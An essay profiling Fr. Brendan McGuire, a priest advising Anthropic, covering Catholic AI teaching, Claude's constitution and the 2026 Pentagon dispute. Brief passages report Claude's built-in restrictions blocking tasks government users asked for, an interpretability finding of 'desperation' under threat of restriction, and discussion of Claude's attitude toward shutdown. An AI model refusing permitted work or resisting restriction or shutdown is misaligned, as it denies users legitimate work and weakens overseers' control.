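# Fr. Brendan McGuire on AI ethics and human dignity

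## Who Brendan McGuire is and where he speaks about AI

Father Brendan McGuire is an Irish-born Catholic priest in Los Altos, California, who advises technology companies on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He was a technology executive in Silicon Valley before he became a priest in 2000, and he co-founded the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture (ITEC), a partnership between a Jesuit university in California and a Vatican department. He argues that AI must serve human dignity and the common good, and that the Church should work directly with the companies building it. In 2026 he drew press attention mostly for his part in consultations at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot.

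### Career

McGuire studied engineering and computer science at Trinity College Dublin in the 1980s, where he worked on cryptosystems, which keep data secret. He then moved to the United States and, according to Observer's *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I* (2026), became executive director of the Personal Computer Memory Card International Association (PCMCIA), a consortium of hardware manufacturers that set a common standard for the credit-card-sized cards that once added memory or modems to laptops. Other accounts are vaguer about the job. Gervasini (2026) wrote only that he worked for the association, in *Magnifica Humanitas seen deepening Church-tech ties, former Silicon Valley exec says*, and Mares called him a technology executive in *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics*.

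In August 2026, McGuire became an adviser to AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies on AI ethics. The biography it posted afterward, *Fr. Brendan McGuire*, shows that his work as a priest has also involved a good deal of management. He spent sixteen years as pastor of Holy Spirit Parish and more than twelve as vicar general (a bishop's chief deputy) of the Diocese of San José. He founded a network of Catholic elementary schools and was the first board chair of a financial services organization for Catholic and other nonprofits. He is now pastor of St. Simon Parish in Los Altos, whose congregation includes AI researchers.

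He never lost touch with the industry. Friends from his first career became chief executives and finance chiefs, and some people in the industry now come to him for confession. The Information reported that executives from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have sought his counsel. Few clergy have such access, and it means he speaks about these companies as a friend and confidant of people who run them.

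### The Catholic ideas he starts from

McGuire argues from Catholic social teaching, the Church's moral teaching on society, work, the economy, war and technology. Popes have set it out, mainly in letters, since 1891, when Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution with *Rerum Novarum*. The present pope took the name Leo XIV in 2025. Kim Daniels told KQED that the name referred to *Rerum Novarum*, and that within two days of his election the pope had described AI as one of the "new things" he felt called to respond to.

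Human dignity, in this teaching, is the worth every person has by being human, and it does not depend on their abilities, productivity, health, age or employment. The common good means the social conditions that let all people and groups flourish. A technology could therefore raise total wealth and still fail to serve the common good, if the gains went to its owners and other people ended up worse off.

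The Vatican has applied these ideas to AI in two main documents. *Antiqua et Nova*, on artificial and human intelligence, came out in January 2025 from two Vatican departments, or dicasteries, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. In a March opinion article, McGuire (2026) called it the Church's most comprehensive statement on AI so far.

That description was accurate for about two months, until Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on May 25, 2026. An encyclical is a papal letter of high teaching authority, and this one is about the human person in the time of AI. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* estimates its length at about 40,000 words. The pope had signed it on May 15, a date The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interpreted as a reference to Leo XIII's letter. In it, he calls for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the assumption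 that technical power brings a right to govern. McGuire told Gervasini's network, the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, that the first half surveys earlier social teaching. He directed viewers to the third chapter, on AI itself, and the fourth, on its impact.

### How ITEC began

The institute grew out of contacts between the Vatican and Silicon Valley that began in about 2016. Church officials started meeting technology leaders in Rome, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, in a series called the Minerva Dialogues. Pope Francis assigned the follow-up to Bishop Paul Tighe, an Irish official who is now secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, told Religion News Service he had heard that Francis wanted American Jesuit universities to take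 the matter up (*Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that’s reshaping the AI ethics debate*, 2026). Green's account is secondhand, but Tighe did visit Santa Clara, which is a Jesuit university.

McGuire told journalists in Rome that friends in California's tech industry had come to him worried about what they saw emerging, according to *Silicon Valley priest* (2026), Nhip Cau Tam Giao's reprint of a Vatican News report. Some wanted to leave the industry, and others asked what they could do. He began to bring groups together, and around 2017 or 2018, with Tighe's help, these meetings became "listening sessions".

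His biography and Mares both date the founding of ITEC to 2019, as a formal partnership between the Markkula Center and Tighe's dicastery. The public launch seems to have come later. In 2023 the institute published a handbook on ethics for technology companies, and the center's *Meet the Silicon Valley Priest Helping Vatican Push for Ethical AI* presents the institute and the handbook as a single launch. The center called McGuire a steering committee member at the time, but later accounts call him a co-founder. Some coverage gave the pope too much credit. A newspaper story that the center posted as *Pope Francis Publishes Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* lists Francis as a co-author of the guidelines. The center says it did the work itself, with support from the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture.

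### Training, interpretability and Claude's constitution

Much of what McGuire says about AI depends on how developers make a language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT. Such a model is an enormous set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, a computer predicts each next word or piece of a word in a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a string of abuse equally fluently, because the training text contains both.

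In later stages, the developer has the model answer questions and carry out tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. No one writes the finished model's behavior line by line. McGuire had this in mind when he told The Washington Post, in an April 2026 article reprinted by Beliefnet (2026), that Anthropic's staff are "growing something" without fully knowing how it will turn out.

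Claude's constitution describes the values and conduct Anthropic trains its Claude models toward. The company published the current version in January 2026. Its in-house philosopher, Amanda Askell, wrote it with other employees and took advice from outside experts. According to Scientific American, Anthropic trains Claude to criticize and revise its own answers against the written principles. As Green understands it, the company cannot write a rule for every case Claude will face, so it tries to give the model a general disposition toward good behavior.

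Training changes how a model behaves without showing why. Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside the model. In one experiment described by The Washington Post, Anthropic researchers found that the threat of being restricted activated something they labeled "desperation" in an AI assistant. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who became McGuire's main contact there, leads the company's interpretability team.

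### His contacts with Anthropic

Religion News Service gives the most detailed chronology. In October 2025, a colleague introduced Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, by email to Olah, an atheist who was looking for Catholic voices on ethical questions about AI. Camosy brought in Green, and in December Green and McGuire visited Anthropic for what Green called an "exploratory meeting". A one-day meeting followed in January 2026. When Anthropic published the constitution that month, it listed Green, Tighe and McGuire among its "external commenters".

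McGuire's recollection fits this. He told the journalists in Rome that he had met Olah the previous autumn, and called him "a dear friend". However, Gervasini wrote that Anthropic approached the Vatican in 2024, and the AI and Faith biography dates the outreach to "2024 and 2025". The wording of the two passages is so similar that they probably come from a single text, and neither mentions a specific meeting or letter from 2024. Anthropic could have approached Rome before McGuire was involved, but the last quarter of 2025 is the better documented start for him. If December was his first visit, he had only a few weeks to comment on the text that Anthropic published in January.

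Journalists have described his part in the constitution in stronger and weaker terms. Observer wrote that he "helped Anthropic shape" it. National Catholic Reporter (2026) counted him among several Catholics who contributed to the drafting, and Bryan (2026), in *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in*, credited him with contributing to revisions. Anthropic's own label, external commenter, is the most modest and probably the most reliable, since the company's employees wrote the document. Gervasini and the biography give its length as 23,000 words and The Washington Post as 29,000, but none explains how the words were counted.

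The contact continued after publication. In late March 2026 McGuire was one of about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders at a two-day summit at Anthropic's headquarters. One participant said they spent more time with the interpretability team than with anyone else. (Religion News Service puts a gathering of the same size in April, but The Washington Post had already reported the March date by mid-April.) By June McGuire was describing monthly conversations, "mostly with Anthropic". In Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026), he also described a two-day session with Tighe and Green in which the first day was spent with Anthropic and the second with other developers, including OpenAI and Google.

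McGuire is therefore an outside adviser whom Anthropic consults. One reprint of Mares's profile is titled *Who is Brendan McGuire, California pastor and AI consultant?* (2026), and "consultant" might suggest a fee, but Observer, Mares, Gervasini and the AI and Faith biography give no information on whether the company pays him.

### The public record

Nearly all of McGuire's public statements about AI reach readers as quotations chosen by journalists. The exception is his opinion article of March 18, 2026, which defended Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That makes it the best single source for his reasoning, though it leaves out some of his ties to Anthropic. He told readers that he was writing a book with Claude, but not that he had visited the company or that it had named him, two months earlier, as a commenter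 on Claude's constitution.

From the summer on he spoke more often to other clergy. In July he was the guest on a preaching podcast, America Magazine's *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026). On September 28 he addressed the priests of the Archdiocese of Los Angeles at their annual gathering. Cisneros (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley’s Fr. Brendan McGuire tells LA priests to engage with AI* that his talk covered how AI models work, their uses in ministry, and the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

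| Date | Occasion | Kind | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Launch of the ITEC handbook | Interviews with the San Francisco Examiner and Gizmodo | Markkula Center for Applied Ethics |
| March 18, 2026 | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Opinion article in his own words | McGuire |
| March 31, 2026 | His work on Claude's constitution | Interview and profile | Observer |
| April 2026 | The late March summit at Anthropic | Quotations in a Washington Post news story | Beliefnet |
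| May 25, 2026 | Presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* in Rome | Remarks to journalists, and an interview with OSV News | Crux; Nhip Cau Tam Giao; Mares |
| June 1, 2026 | The encyclical and the technology industry | Television interview with EWTN | Gervasini |
| July 17, 2026 | AI and the writing of homilies | Podcast | America Magazine |
| September 28, 2026 | Annual gathering of Los Angeles priests | Talk | Cisneros |
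| Undated | His counsel to AI executives | Profile | The Information |

The record is thinner than the number of articles suggests. Crux and Mares quote the same remarks from Rome about people of "genuine goodwill" in AI companies, and McGuire's comparison with the conflict in Northern Ireland appears in both Crux and the Vatican News report. Bryan appears to combine two separate statements, one from The Washington Post and one from Observer, into a single quotation. A web search found no public appearance by McGuire after the Los Angeles talk and no homily of his on AI.

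## How he applies human dignity and the common good to AI

### All of humanity, or a handful

McGuire praised *Magnifica Humanitas* mainly for changing the question about AI. In his television interview with Gervasini's network, he said the pope had asked how all of humanity can flourish with AI "instead of the other way around", which presumably means asking how AI can prosper and leaving people to adapt to it. He also said the pope wants to know what is good "for all of us", not only for "a handful of people".

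That second question uses the common good as a test of who gains. Human dignity is more like a limit on what anyone may do to a person, however large the gain. A government could use AI to make most people safer and still violate dignity if it did so by watching everyone or letting a machine decide whom to kill.

McGuire said the encyclical had "raised questions more than got answers", and that the answers would have to come from dialogue. He rejected the complaint that the pope had spoken too late, though he thinks "the window is closing".

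He picked out two biblical images from the text. In Genesis, the people of Babel, who share one language, try to make a name for themselves by building a tower that reaches heaven, but God confuses their speech and scatters them. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court in the fifth century BC, got the king's permission to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. The Book of Nehemiah lists the priests, goldsmiths, perfume makers and merchants who repaired sections of the wall, and some households repaired the part facing their own homes. McGuire's lesson from the story was that "everyone has a role", and his own list of builders included families, engineers, journalists and philosophers.

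He summarizes Babel a little loosely as a place where people build for their own purposes. The builders in Genesis cooperate closely on a single plan, and their fault is closer to pride than to selfishness. That version may fit AI better, since a few well-organized companies do most of the building. In the Jerusalem story, everyone builds, but Nehemiah directs the work under a king's authority. The story therefore supports wide participation but doesn't show who should decide when the builders disagree.

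### The article of March 2026

McGuire had taken a side in one such disagreement two months before the encyclical. The government had cut Anthropic off for keeping its limits on surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human taking part in the decision. McGuire argued in the National Catholic Reporter that the Church's teaching supported the company.

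He began with AI surveillance, quoting the warning in *Antiqua et Nova* that it threatens "the boundaries of a person's inner life". He also quoted its judgment that such surveillance is unjustifiable when it aims to exploit people, restrict their freedom, or benefit a few at the expense of the many. On weapons, he cited Leo XIV's message for the 2026 World Day of Peace, in which the pope called delegating life-and-death decisions to machines an "unprecedented and destructive betrayal" of humanist principles. McGuire added that the Holy See's representative at the UN Conference on Disarmament had called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons.

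McGuire concluded from these texts that Anthropic's two limits were "moral absolutes" rather than corporate policy preferences. He wrote that the position of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was grounded in Church teaching, whether or not Amodei would describe it that way.

Finally, McGuire turned to the government. Catholic social teaching holds that authority exists to serve the common good, and he wrote that it does not exist to consolidate power or punish conscience. He therefore condemned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He argued that engineers who try to take ethics seriously would learn from the label that their conscience is a liability.

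### Checking his facts

Some of the article's facts need correcting, and the most important correction helps his case. McGuire wrote that Anthropic refused to renew a $200 million contract unless the Pentagon accepted two conditions. Judge Rita Lin described a different sequence of events in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, dated from July 2025 and had more than a year left. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always ruled out the two uses those conditions barred. In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. Because the Pentagon was asking for the new terms, it is harder to accuse Anthropic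 of grabbing new power over the military.

McGuire was right that the label was meant for enemies. Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. A 2012 Pentagon instruction mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". But he gave the label too much effect. On its own it kept Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems. The wider exclusion came from two social media posts on February 27, in which President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. (The article is also slightly out on the lawsuit, which Anthropic filed on March 9 and not in the week of publication.)

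His claim about surveillance law is harder to judge. McGuire wrote flatly that AI mass surveillance of Americans is not currently illegal. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, wrote that it is illegal and that the military had no interest in it. The two men may have had different practices in mind. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of agencies buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these records, which reveal little individually, into a picture of a person's whole life. If Amodei is right that current law allows this, a Pentagon promise to stay within the law would not prevent it. McGuire's claim is too broad, but the legal gap he was worried about seems real.

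### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases on the same day because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Lin decided the California case on August 27, mostly in the company's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She did not believe officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that the company was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing that "we are very close here". Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and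 baseless'* that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one on September 25, in the case about the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national security work. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it saw as essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

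For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

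Lin's ruling supports McGuire's argument more than the appeals ruling does, although she wrote about punishing speech and he wrote about punishing conscience. The appeals ruling conflicts with only part of his complaint that the government penalized a refusal. The majority accepted that the refusal led to the exclusion but regarded the exclusion as a precaution, not a penalty.

His principle also covers less than the tone of his article suggests. Both Lin and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Catholic teaching does not oblige a government to buy from a company that will not meet its terms. McGuire can fairly object only to what the government did beyond dropping the product. The clearest example is Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, because it covered business unrelated to the military.

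### Who should set the limits

McGuire himself raised the objection that private companies should not permanently replace democratic lawmakers. He agreed with it and noted that Amodei does too. But he replied that Congress had not acted, and that Anthropic had "found itself holding the only available line".

This works better for surveillance, where he could point to a gap in the law, than for weapons, where he did not identify one. Anthropic's limits also applied only to its own product. Huamani reported that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, so McGuire overstated what the refusal achieved. But this also weakens the objection, because a supplier that turns down a job leaves its customer free to hire someone else and Congress free to legislate. Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military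 makes operational decisions, but Hegseth had told the company days earlier that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

Michael's objection is more difficult, and it concerns McGuire's own work. In a March interview with CNBC, quoted in The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?*, he complained of a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution. He said soldiers would end up with ineffective weapons. A disposition that comes from training is much harder for a buyer to spot than a contract term, which the buyer can read and refuse. If a model refused a lawful task during an operation, people could die.

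McGuire did not answer this in his article. He had commented on the document Michael was complaining about, and he wrote approvingly of forming an AI system toward wisdom instead of merely programming it with restrictions. A military buyer could see that approach as the problem.

The evidence for Michael's fear is mixed. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc. Lin looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. She also found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The company cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon tests each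 new model before using it. These facts remove much of the concern about the two limits but do not fully resolve the general worry, because testers can miss behavior they did not think to look for.

### Were the limits "moral absolutes"?

In Catholic moral theology, an absolute is a rule that holds whatever the circumstances and whatever good might come of breaking it. The texts McGuire quoted do not all go that far. The sentence he took from *Antiqua et Nova* depends on the purpose of the surveillance, and a government would reply that its purpose is to protect the public. A moratorium is not absolute either, because it can end. Leo XIV's language of betrayal is stronger. Pope Francis came closest to an absolute in 2024, in a sentence that McGuire did not use but that appears in National Catholic Register's *Anthropic’s Break With the Pentagon Ignites AI Ethics Debate*: "No machine should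 ever choose to take the life of a human being."

Anthropic's limit on weapons was not absolute. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's AI is not reliable enough to run them and that the proper guardrails do not exist yet, and he said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. Michael later stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its red lines. If his account is accurate, at least one of the two limits was negotiable in practice.

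The surveillance limit was closer to a principle. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values but supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. In Catholic teaching, foreigners have the same dignity as Americans, so by his own premises McGuire should favor a wider limit than the one he praised.

The refusal can still be sincere. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and a company can refuse in good conscience to sell something because it is unsafe. McGuire's word "conscience" fits the case much better than "absolutes". But the Church and Anthropic may agree about weapons only temporarily. If the technology becomes reliable and someone builds the guardrails, Anthropic's stated reasons would allow what Francis ruled out, which readers of McGuire's article would not expect.

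Fourteen Catholic scholars had avoided this problem in a friend-of-the-court brief five days earlier. Four of them, including Charles Camosy and Brian Green, who both had contacts at Anthropic, wrote the main argument. The scholars supported the company but called their position on weapons "more strident", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* (2026). They would reject lethal autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable".

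Their reason comes from the Catholic theory of just war. They argued that for any violent act, a human being must judge whether the force is proportionate to the military goal and whether it spares noncombatants. Such judgments take practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching", so a weapon that acts without human judgment can never meet these conditions. On surveillance, they appealed to subsidiarity, the idea that the smallest and most local competent body should handle a decision, as McKeown explained in *Catholic ethicists file amicus brief backing Anthropic in Pentagon dispute*. Mass surveillance moves the power to watch and judge people to a distant central authority. This objection applies even when the authority means well, and McGuire's quotation from *Antiqua et Nova* did not include an objection of that kind.

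The scholars' argument about weapons is open to challenge, because a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area, against a defined kind of target, has arguably already made the required judgment. The scholars would need to show why that judgment has to be made at the moment of each attack. Still, they gave reasons that someone outside the Church can examine, while McGuire relied mostly on what popes and Vatican departments had already said.

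## Risks and benefits of generative AI, and whether it can be formed toward good

The Pentagon dispute was about two uses of AI that McGuire would rule out. He also worries about ordinary use of AI and about companies moving too fast. These worries lead to his most unusual claim, that people can form a model's judgment toward good in roughly the way they form a person's.

### The dangers he names

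After the encyclical's presentation, McGuire told Mares that he worried most about humanity "not taking this moment seriously", and that AI could "go very wrong for us" if people stayed silent. He included people who don't use AI, since it will affect them too. But his complaint doesn't cover everyone who avoids chatbots. Jim Morin, a priest who teaches at a Nebraska seminary, writes in *A Disembodied Gospel* that he refuses to use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and argues that other priests should avoid AI as well. Morin has at least thought the matter through and spoken up, which is what McGuire asks of non-users.

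The race between developers also worries McGuire. He was struck by Leo XIV's call for a "disarmament of the algorithms", and told Mares that there is an "algorithmic race" under way that is dangerous "just like the nuclear arms race". It is less clear what disarming would involve. The pope is challenging the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern, and On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* quotes his phrase about the "distorting effects of technological power". Mares explains the call as a deliberate slowing of the competition. These are separate demands, and a company could meet either without the other. McGuire's own comment, that "we need to be thoughtful about that", is milder than both.

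The nuclear comparison fits the incentives AI labs face. Chris Olah of Anthropic said at the presentation that every major lab is under geopolitical and commercial pressure, in addition to its own ambition. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this. It filed to go public on June 1, according to Gervasini, and within days it was urging a pause or slowdown in AI development because humans might lose control, as reported in Catholic World Report's *Anthropic urges ‘pause’ or ‘slowdown’ of AI development after Leo’s encyclical* (2026). A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down first. McGuire told journalists in Rome that he believes the industry would give up some profit to slow development, but the pressures Olah described count against that prediction.

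The comparison is less useful for working out a remedy. American and Soviet negotiators could count missiles, which had no everyday civilian use. Software is easy to copy, and millions of people, including McGuire, use chatbots every day. He doesn't want the models destroyed, so by "disarmament" he must mean something closer to restraint.

Olah gave the strongest warning about lost work at the presentation. Crux quotes him as saying that AI may displace human labor "at a very large scale", and that supporting the people displaced would then be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". He added that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains of AI globally. By the Catholic standards McGuire starts from, a person who loses a job to a machine keeps their full dignity, but the common good suffers if nothing replaces the wage.

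McGuire's remaining fear is that, unless people intervene, the models will "just reflect back the good and evil of the world", a prospect he described to Observer as horrifying.

### Extinction, and the talk in Los Angeles

McGuire told Mares that his view falls between those of people who expect AI to destroy humanity and people who expect it to be "the great savior of humanity". He had to be more specific when he spoke to the priests of the Archdiocese of Los Angeles on September 28, 2026, at their annual Presbyteral Day in the conference center of the city's cathedral.

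McGuire discussed the fear of extinction as well as how AI models work and how they can be used in ministry. Cisneros reports that he referred to recent statements by alarmed technology workers. "We can't ignore what they're saying," he told the priests, because the "emerging behaviors" the workers see are frightening them. Emerging, or emergent, behaviors are things a model does that its developers did not plan. He said of extinction, "I don't think it's probable."

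Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could give that answer, and so could someone who puts it at one in three. Either would have good reason to demand precautions. McGuire's practical advice doesn't depend on the number. He told the priests that "all of humanity is on the line," that they "cannot stand on the sidelines," and that, as leaders, they should be struggling with AI and working with it.

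The pope sounded calmer on the same day, when he told journalists on his flight home from France that the prospect of AI destroying humanity does not keep him up at night, according to The Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*. The two men could still agree about how likely that is, since a person can take a danger seriously without losing sleep over it.

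McGuire's case for alarm rests largely on the testimony of insiders, who know the systems best. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Cal Newport gives a reason to discount some of their alarm. He describes an industry full of "religious fervor", whose engineers try to appease a "digital deity" they imagine they have summoned. People in that state might be frightened by very little, but they might also be right, and the way to find out is to study the behaviors that frighten them. McGuire would have given the priests more evidence by describing one or two of these behaviors in detail.

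### Fire, homilies and *The Soul of AI*

McGuire is also enthusiastic about AI. When The Information asked him for a metaphor, he chose the discovery of fire, which changed humanity and became "essential for human life". He then laughed and said, "Maybe that's a bit too much, but we're certainly discovering something massive."

McGuire withdrew the scale of his comparison between AI and fire but kept the rest, which raises a different problem. Fire can warm a house or burn it down depending on how people use it, and nobody tries to give it a good character. If AI were like fire, the ethics would lie entirely with its users and whoever writes the safety rules. McGuire thinks some of the ethics can be built into AI itself, so the comparison conveys his enthusiasm but doesn't fit his argument as well.

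His concrete examples of benefit come mostly from his own work. On America Magazine's preaching podcast, he said that if a priest gets up to speak without having written a homily, ChatGPT or Claude will "do a better job than you". He was comparing chatbots only with unprepared priests, so the remark reads as criticism of those priests as much as praise for chatbots. Louis Cameli, writing in the same magazine, describes a friend who heard a homily that was well organized and seemed accurate, and who came away feeling that AI had generated it. Even if the friend was wrong, his reaction suggests that a congregation wants more from a homily than order and accuracy, and a priest who has AI write his homilies could lose that without noticing.

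The more ambitious example is *The Soul of AI*, the book McGuire has been writing with Claude. In his March article, McGuire described many months of "direct collaborative dialogue" with the model and called the book both a theological argument and a "lived demonstration" that people can steer AI toward wisdom. Less than two weeks later, Observer called it a novel about a disenchanted monk and his AI companion. Both descriptions can be true, since novelists often argue through stories, but a reader of McGuire's article would probably expect a work of theology.

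It is also unclear whether the book is out. Observer reported at the end of March that it was still in progress and that its title, including the subtitle *A Priest, an Algorithm, and the Search for Wisdom*, was provisional. National Catholic Reporter's author page for McGuire credits him with a book of that title, as if it were finished. A web search found no publisher or bookseller offering it, so the page may have listed the book before it was published.

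The book can offer only limited evidence that AI can be formed toward good, because a priest with a theology degree chose the subject, asked the questions and decided which of Claude's sentences to keep. Much of any wisdom in the result may be his. A better test would be how Claude responds to a user who lacks his judgment or who wants something harmful from it.

### How he thinks a model's judgment forms

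McGuire concedes that AI has no soul. He then says, in Observer's paraphrase, that humans and machines both develop judgment through "iteration, correction and exposure to the full spectrum of human behavior".

Exposure, correction and iteration each have a counterpart in training. In the first stage, the model is exposed to human writing and learns from it, including the cruel and dishonest parts. Later, its answers are scored to correct it, and this is repeated over a great many attempts. A model that stopped at exposure would reflect both good and evil, which is what McGuire fears. He concludes that people must help the machines to "be tilted towards good".

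McGuire prefers formation to a list of prohibitions. He told The Washington Post that developers need to put "ethical thinking into the machine" so that it can adjust to whatever comes up. A rule against giving medical advice, for example, would prevent some bad answers, but it would also stop a model from telling a frightened parent to call an ambulance.

Even the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists and has criticized Anthropic's approach, points out that every lab shapes its models' dispositions, whatever it calls the result. OpenAI does so with a specification and adjustable personalities. The institute also cites recent research suggesting that models from several labs develop stable preferences that carry over into their behavior. A neutral chatbot is therefore not really available, and the remaining questions are which dispositions chatbots have and how deep they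 go.

The parallel with human learning is weaker when it comes to correction. A child whose parents scold her for lying can ask why it matters, see that she has hurt someone, and feel ashamed. Years later she may decide that her parents were wrong about something else. Scoring shapes a model from outside by rewarding whatever the scorer likes. If an answer that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one, training can favor either. The same method would push a model toward cruelty if the scorer rewarded cruel answers. Anthropic has Claude criticize its own answers against written principles, which comes closer to teaching by reasons, but the company still chooses the principles.

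McGuire's analogy supports his advice that developers should attend to character as well as rules, but it doesn't show that the advice will work. A parent can usually tell over many years whether a child has learned a lesson, while a developer has to judge from tests and from interpretability research, which is still young.

### The March meeting and his effect on the constitution

Anthropic discussed formation at the late March summit that McGuire attended. About 15 Christian guests came from churches, universities and business, and senior researchers joined them for a private dinner. The Washington Post spoke to four participants. Brian Green, the Santa Clara ethicist, said the central questions were "What does it mean to give someone moral formation?" and how to make sure that Claude "behaves itself".

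The group discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, situations that clergy know well. They also discussed what attitude Claude should take toward its own shutdown and whether it could be a "child of God". Green said that AI sentience was not central to the meetings. Another participant, who spoke anonymously, said that some staff did not want to rule out that they were making a creature to whom they owed a moral duty, while others found that way of talking unhelpful. The same participant said that the conversations visibly affected some senior employees.

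Some guests initially wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, but all four who spoke to the newspaper came away thinking that the company sincerely wanted outside views. Their impression counts for something, but sincerity is a minimal standard and doesn't show that the company changed anything in response. The Cosmos Institute says that Anthropic has since held more than a dozen such gatherings with various traditions. Some participants received bound copies of Claude's constitution, and several thought the design was meant to look like scripture.

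McGuire's influence on that document is hard to determine. The summit can't have affected the version Anthropic published in January, two months before it. He sent comments before publication, and Observer says he offered a perspective on how to make the model "more discerning". In Catholic usage, discernment is the practiced weighing of which course is truly good when several look acceptable. The idea suits a document that relies more on judgment than on rules, but Anthropic's staff wrote the document and may well have reached that approach without him. None of the articles and interviews about his role identifies a sentence he added or changed.

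### Does he mean "conscience" literally?

Observer quotes McGuire as calling the development of judgment through practice and correction "the genuine formation of a conscience". Taken literally, this would put him at odds with Church teaching. The Catechism defines conscience as a judgment of reason by which a human person recognizes the moral quality of an act. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that, between a machine and a human being, only the human is truly a moral agent, who acts freely and answers for the consequences. Tony Magliano (2026), in *Making a Difference*, summarizes *Magnifica Humanitas* as teaching that no machine has, or can ever have, the capacity for moral discernment, though McGuire hoped to help Claude become "discerning".

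Other Catholics who write about AI are careful on this point. Bryan welcomed the March summit but insisted that Claude is still an artifact, without a soul or free will, and incapable of "genuine virtue in the Christian sense". Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'* reports on a roundtable about AI that the US bishops released on November 29, 2026. One of the four speakers was McGuire's bishop, Oscar Cantú of San José, who chairs the bishops' AI task force. The phrase in the headline fits poorly with McGuire's article, which contrasts an AI "oriented toward wisdom" with one "weaponized as a tool".

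McGuire probably doesn't mean "conscience" literally. He is a Catholic priest who denies that AI has a soul, so he can hardly believe that it has a conscience in the full sense. He was careful with the term in the March article, where he credited Anthropic, not Claude, with "something like institutional conscience". Observer's subtitle, "something resembling a conscience", is closer to a defensible version of his view than the word "genuine" is.

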